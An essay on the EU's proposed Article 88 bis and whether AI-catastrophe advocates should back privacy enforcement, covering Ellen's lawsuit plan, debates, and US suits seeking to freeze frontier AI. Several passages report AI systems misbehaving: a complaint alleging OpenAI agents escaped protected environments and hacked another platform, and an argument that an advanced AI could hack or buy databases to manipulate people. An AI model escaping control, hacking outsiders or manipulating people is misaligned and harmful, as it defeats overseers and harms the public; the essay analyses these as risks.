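noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the result "digital expropriation". It argues that the law would in general presume that an AI company's interest outweighs the rights of the people in its data. The rule would extend to people who have never used the company's products and to messages they typed decades ago. noyb also dismisses the safeguards. Article 21 already gives people a right to object in specific cases, and Article 24 already obliges companies to take the measures needed to comply with the GDPR. Repeating them in Article 88 bis adds nothing, in its view.

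noyb is mostly right about the safeguards. Extending Article 21 to every legal basis would be a small gain, because it already covers legitimate interest, on which developers who train on scraped or posted text nearly always rely. The Council has also given up the unconditional objection that the Commission proposed, which would have been a real improvement for them.

If the balancing test survives, as Cornelißen says, the claim that AI processing would automatically be lawful goes too far. A developer would still have to show that it needed the data, and an authority could still find that people's rights came first. ETUCE argues more carefully that by naming AI development in the law, the EU risks creating a presumption that such processing is valuable, which would favour developers whenever the test is applied.

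That tilt would matter in a dispute like Meta's. In 2024 the DPC could tell Meta that the legal basis for its plan was uncertain and that it should wait for the EDPB. Under Article 88 bis, Meta could reply that the legislature had already accepted the basis. The DPC would then have to show what was wrong with this particular plan, such as the use of unnecessary data or an objection form that people could not find. It could still obtain changes to the plan, but would find a long pause harder to justify.

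### Who would gain

Supporters say the current uncertainty mainly hurts European companies. In *Digital Omnibus on Data* (2026), the European AI Forum complains of unclear law, enforcement that varies by country, and compliance burdens, and says the United States and China have meanwhile made large-scale training easier. Ireland's European affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, said the Council's package would cut compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

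Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative and one of the two lead negotiators in the European Parliament, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. But according to Ströbele Romero, Salla would prefer European data to stay with European companies, and wants it included in trade talks so that American companies at least have to pay for it.

noyb expects the opposite of what supporters promise, because few European companies have as much data as the American platforms or the money to compete with them. It has a point about the largest models. A clearer rule would save a start-up some legal fees, but it would also clear the way for Meta and Google to train on posts and messages that no start-up has. Supporters could answer that smaller companies suffer more from legal uncertainty, since they cannot afford a year of talks with a regulator. Both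 effects seem likely, and both would make training easier.

### What remains in Parliament

The Council's text is only a negotiating position. Parliament must adopt its own position before talks can start, and its two lead negotiators disagree sharply. Salla wants what she calls a real deregulation agenda. Her counterpart Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, says there can be no compromises on data protection. By early October the two were working through more than 1,500 amendments from other members, Ströbele Romero reported. Rijo cites a count by noyb that found 248 of the amendments from Salla's own group, the European People's Party, would weaken privacy.

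Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The Council said that Ireland would lead the talks on its behalf, but Ireland's presidency ends on 31 December, so Lithuania will probably lead them instead. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a single text and both adopt it before any version of Article 88 bis becomes law.

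## Should people worried about catastrophic AI risk back privacy enforcement?

Three months before Italy acted against OpenAI, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who feared extinction from AI had spent well over a decade trying to make it safe and had barely considered slowing it down. Grace listed ways to do this, from persuading researchers to stop to restricting the supply of computing power. The list did not include privacy law, but Grace mentioned it elsewhere in the essay as a rule that slows research. Grace had recently run a survey and understood EU law to require deleting a participant's data, on request, from everywhere it had gone. Dealing with this and with ethics-board requirements made up perhaps more than half the work on the survey.

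Grace admitted possibly misreading the rules. A survey is also a poor guide to the burden on a frontier developer, which can hire lawyers and spends vastly more on computing. But Grace warned against treating a regulation as worthless just because it would not hinder every dangerous project. On that view, privacy enforcement could be worth backing even if it only slowed some developers slightly.

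In the discussion beneath the essay, Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of the research programme AI Safety Camp, suggested that privacy movements could help, arguing that they would push to ban training on human-generated data if they took their own principles seriously. Another participant doubted this. Movements win support for remedies that fit the harms they complain about, so privacy campaigners would ask for something like the GDPR, not a limit on how much computing power goes into a model. Even their most ambitious demands would leave developers free to train on AI-generated text and on whatever users handed over under the terms of service.

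A campaigner who had worked on internet privacy since the 1990s then wrote that the movement had not stopped companies and governments from collecting everyone's data, but had done better at limiting what they could do with it. The campaigner said the movement's members cared much more about what a model does to society than about its size, so they would be natural allies for research into better-aligned models but not for a ban on models above a certain size. Ellen conceded the point.

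The Italian case fits the campaigner's description. The Garante asked OpenAI for notices, objection forms and age checks, but did not ask how capable the company's next model would be.

### Ellen's plan to sue over data

Ellen kept looking for a legal route, and in the 2023 funding request *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling* asked for $40,000 to spend six months preparing legal action against AI companies. Further money would pay for specific projects, such as research towards a European copyright case ($45,000) and four weeks of work by two legal experts comparing routes for restricting scraping in the EU ($48,000).

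The plan was to start with what Ellen called "data laundering", the scraping of people's work and personal data to build commercial models, and later move on to unsafe uses and pollution from computing. Courts could enforce existing laws immediately, without new legislation or an international agreement. Because models are trained on data, limiting that data could affect a model before its release. The plan would also draw support from many more people than those who worry about extinction. Ellen counted more than 25 organisations already acting for communities harmed by AI companies' use of their data, and thought that paying for these organisations' cases might ease the hostility between those communities and AI safety researchers.

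Privacy violations have been harder to establish than Ellen expected. Ellen considered them fairly easy to establish, along with copyright and work-contract violations, particularly in the EU. The Garante investigated OpenAI for 19 months but left Ireland to decide whether legitimate interest can justify training, and the Irish court case against X ended without a ruling on the same question.

A privacy complaint has one practical advantage over the lawsuits Ellen had in mind. Anyone whose data is involved can complain to an authority for free, and the authority pays for the investigation. But the authority also decides how hard to pursue the case and what outcome to accept.

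### Objections and replies

Critics in the online discussion thought the plan was badly targeted. An AI that runs on nuclear power is as dangerous as one that runs on coal, so winning an argument about pollution would not make AI safer. Similarly, a developer could meet artists' complaint by paying them fair royalties and still keep the model. Ellen replied that artists wanted the right to refuse, not just money.

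A supporter of the plan answered with an analogy. Suppose environmentalists want to stop a coal power station, and local residents are suing because the developer never got proper planning permission and the station would spoil their view. Moving the station would satisfy the residents but not the environmentalists. Even so, the environmentalists would be foolish not to support the lawsuit. It costs the developer money, delays the project and damages the developer's reputation, and the project may collapse because new sites are hard to find.

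The analogy depends on new sites being hard to find. So far, AI developers have easily found ways to continue. X gave up one batch of posts and kept developing Grok, and Meta released new models while it waited for permission to use its European posts. A final ruling against all training on scraped personal data would be much more like losing the only site, but no European authority has issued one against a frontier developer.

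One critic argued that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had weakened its own powers by bringing antitrust cases against technology companies and losing them. Ellen agreed that this was a serious risk, and had warned in the funding request that a badly prepared case could set a bad precedent. The plan was to prepare carefully and favour Europe, where most national courts are not formally bound by earlier judgments. This only partly reduces the risk, because a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on the meaning of the GDPR binds every national court. A victory may not last either. If Article 88 bis passes, it will resolve in developers' favour much of the legal uncertainty that gave the Irish authority its leverage over Meta.

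One commenter also worried that nuisance lawsuits might alienate sympathetic people inside the AI companies, and thought the lawsuits would probably be no more than a minor irritation to the companies themselves. Ellen thought that years of friendly relations had mainly helped the companies grow, and pointed to animal-welfare groups, which negotiate with companies while increasing public pressure on them. The commenter agreed that safety advocates had relied too heavily on working from the inside. The worry about alienating people applies less to privacy enforcement than to lawsuits funded by safety groups, because companies expect regulators to investigate them.

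Timing is a bigger problem. Laws that respond to harm are a poor fit for an AI that becomes dangerous abruptly, especially during development. Ellen doubted this scenario, arguing that what a model does depends on its interaction with a complicated outside world. An incident in July 2026 favours the critics. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped from supposedly protected environments within OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. A privacy authority that waits for a product launch would act too late to prevent an accident of this kind.

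The law may be slow even after a launch. One critic asked whether any case could finish within six to twelve months, and expected the companies to appeal for as long as they needed. Ellen replied that many lawsuits can run at once and that global agreements take longer, citing the 22 years between the first efforts at nuclear control in 1946 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Italian case supports both sides, since the emergency order took ten days but the dispute over the fine lasted until 2026.

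### Allies with other aims

Some people who would welcome slower AI progress oppose allying with groups that want to restrict AI for other reasons. They argued this in late 2022, when digital artists were protesting against AI-generated images and some safety advocates were tempted to join them.

AI progress depends on computing power, algorithms and data. If a law restricts only data, developers will go on improving the other two. When someone later lifts the restriction or finds a way around it, capabilities could jump, which may be more dangerous than steady progress. Data also shapes the kind of AI that developers build, and a broad restriction might deprive safety researchers of text that would help them make a model safer. And once a country has chosen a regulatory system, it may struggle to replace it with a better one.

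These objections apply less to privacy than to the new copyright laws the artists wanted. The GDPR is already law, so enforcing it does not lock anyone into a new system. Nor has enforcement kept enough data from developers to make a sudden jump likely. The loss of useful data is a more realistic concern, because safety researchers, like developers, need a legal basis for using real conversations in their work.

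Opponents of the alliance also thought it might be mildly dishonest. A group that campaigned for privacy while caring only about delay would mislead its partners, but it could avoid this by stating both aims openly. One reply was that safety advocates should take a well-designed proposal to the other campaigners, explain how it would solve their problem, and work with whoever agreed. Those campaigners will lobby for new rules anyway, whether or not people worried about extinction advise them.

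The opponents conceded that if very powerful AI were less than five years away, there might be little else to do but help vaguely friendly groups pass poorly designed rules. That condition looks much closer to being met now than in 2022. The plaintiffs in the Irreplaceable Education Fund case point out that AI companies themselves say they are rapidly approaching AI that improves itself without human help. But the concession also assumed that safety advocates had no better option, and they now have lawsuits that challenge dangerous development directly.

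### How much developers need personal data

Limiting data works only if developers cannot easily replace what they lose. By OpenAI's own account, public text made up more than 99% of its pre-training data in 2023, so an order to stop using any of it would have set the company back severely.

Privacy law covers only the personal data in a model's training text. A developer can strip the names from a medical paper or a piece of code and keep nearly everything that a model would learn from it. Filtering the whole web this way would be expensive and imperfect, and the resulting model would know less about real people. But it could still become good at hacking, biology or AI research, the abilities that most worry people concerned about catastrophic risk.

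Developers also have other sources of training data. Even in 2023, researchers could train a small but fairly capable model largely on synthetic textbooks. When a commenter asked whether this defeated the plan, Ellen replied that such a model would probably make a decent chatbot but lack ChatGPT's range. Developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as programming problems and is rewarded for correct answers. This needs very little personal data, although it usually starts from a model that has already learned from the web.

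AI companies disclose little about the training data for their newest models, so outsiders cannot tell how much those models still depend on scraped personal data. Meta's pause is the closest there has been to a test, but Meta still had data from the rest of the web, so the pause shows only that a developer can manage without one source.

### Privacy as a defence against manipulation

*Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* makes a case for privacy that does not depend on slowing AI development. An AI needs a good model of a person to manipulate them, and more data improves that model. Companies hold people's messages, searches and locations in separate databases, but an email address or phone number can link the records. A sufficiently advanced AI could buy access to these databases through shell companies, or hack into them. It could then deceive people more effectively, or gradually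 change what they want.

The essay acknowledges limits to this argument. Privacy would do little against an AI that attacked people directly, without needing to deceive them. The proposed remedies are also mostly technical, such as end-to-end encryption and running models on one's own computer.

A commenter who had worked on targeted advertising for several years argued that guarding your privacy protects you from manipulation only if nearly everyone like you does the same. Most people fall into recognisable groups, so a manipulator does not need your data if it has data on enough people in your group. Another commenter said an AI could learn how to manipulate people in general from the many who share their lives freely.

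These replies weaken the argument for individual precautions more than the argument for law, because a law applies to everyone. If authorities made companies collect less data about the whole population, a manipulative AI would have less of it to use. But it could still learn a lot about persuasion from novels, advertisements and public arguments, so the benefit is probably modest.

### Safety monitoring of users

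AI companies look for dangerous use partly by examining people's conversations with chatbots. Those conversations are personal data, so stronger privacy protections could make it harder to catch someone using a chatbot to plan an attack.

The GDPR does not forbid this monitoring. Its recitals list preventing fraud and protecting network security as legitimate interests, and a developer could make a similar case for detecting attempts to build a weapon. The developer would have to explain the monitoring to users, collect only the data it needed, and delete old records when it no longer had a good reason to keep them. The deletion requirement is the most likely to cause trouble, because a company that keeps chats for only a few weeks may miss a dangerous project that someone spreads over many months of innocent-looking questions.

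Technical privacy is a much greater obstacle to detecting misuse than the law is. *I want the deal that the US government got* quotes Anthropic explaining that it has no access to the prompts that the US Department of War enters into its Claude models. That arrangement protects a government's secrets, but it would hide an ordinary customer's misuse equally well. Running models on one's own computer, as the essay on manipulation recommends, would also hide misuse.

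People worried about catastrophic AI risk can support limits on training data without supporting this kind of secrecy. They would need to say so, because many privacy campaigners want both. Monitoring a company's own agents raises fewer problems. In the July escape, for example, OpenAI needed to watch its own software and could have done so without reading anyone's private messages.

### Campaigns that use both arguments, or only one

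The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group in Washington, asked the FTC on 30 March 2023 to halt further commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT models, citing risks to both privacy and public safety. The Garante's president signed the order against OpenAI the same day. The Center's complaint also cited an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The FTC did not order a halt. In October 2026 it demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

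When the privacy group noyb attacked the Irish draft of Article 88 bis in September 2026, it added that governments were proposing this even though leading figures at AI companies were warning of enormous risks from their own products. This was a supporting point in a statement about fundamental rights and corporate profits. noyb used the warnings to argue against giving AI companies more personal data, but it did not ask for a limit on AI capability.

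In the United States, four nonprofits have instead based their case on the danger of AI. On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They asked the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best at the time of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop the companies from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

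The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two are having AI systems recursively improve themselves and trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are releasing systems that could cause a catastrophe, break into outsiders' computers or escape their makers' control.

None of these is a privacy violation. The plaintiffs mention the breach of the Australian health database, but as an example of AI agents acting without human control. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. The harms they allege are to public health and to property such as computer systems, according to the Associated Press report *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

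The case is ambitious, and a judge may well be reluctant to freeze a whole industry under a law about unfair business practices. But the plaintiffs are asking for what catastrophic-risk advocates want. If they won, the companies could not comply by publishing a notice or filtering out names.

State governments are making similar demands. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until they had additional safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The company did not attribute the pause to Florida's motion, and other pressures, including the July escape, may have mattered more. Still, the European privacy cases against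 OpenAI, Meta and X produced no comparable announcement. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, asking a court to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

A group worried about catastrophic risk and working with a limited budget would probably do better to support cases like these than to pay for privacy litigation. Speaking out against Article 88 bis would still cost little and might keep some data out of training. The effect on frontier development is likely to be small, so the main reason to do so would be to protect privacy.
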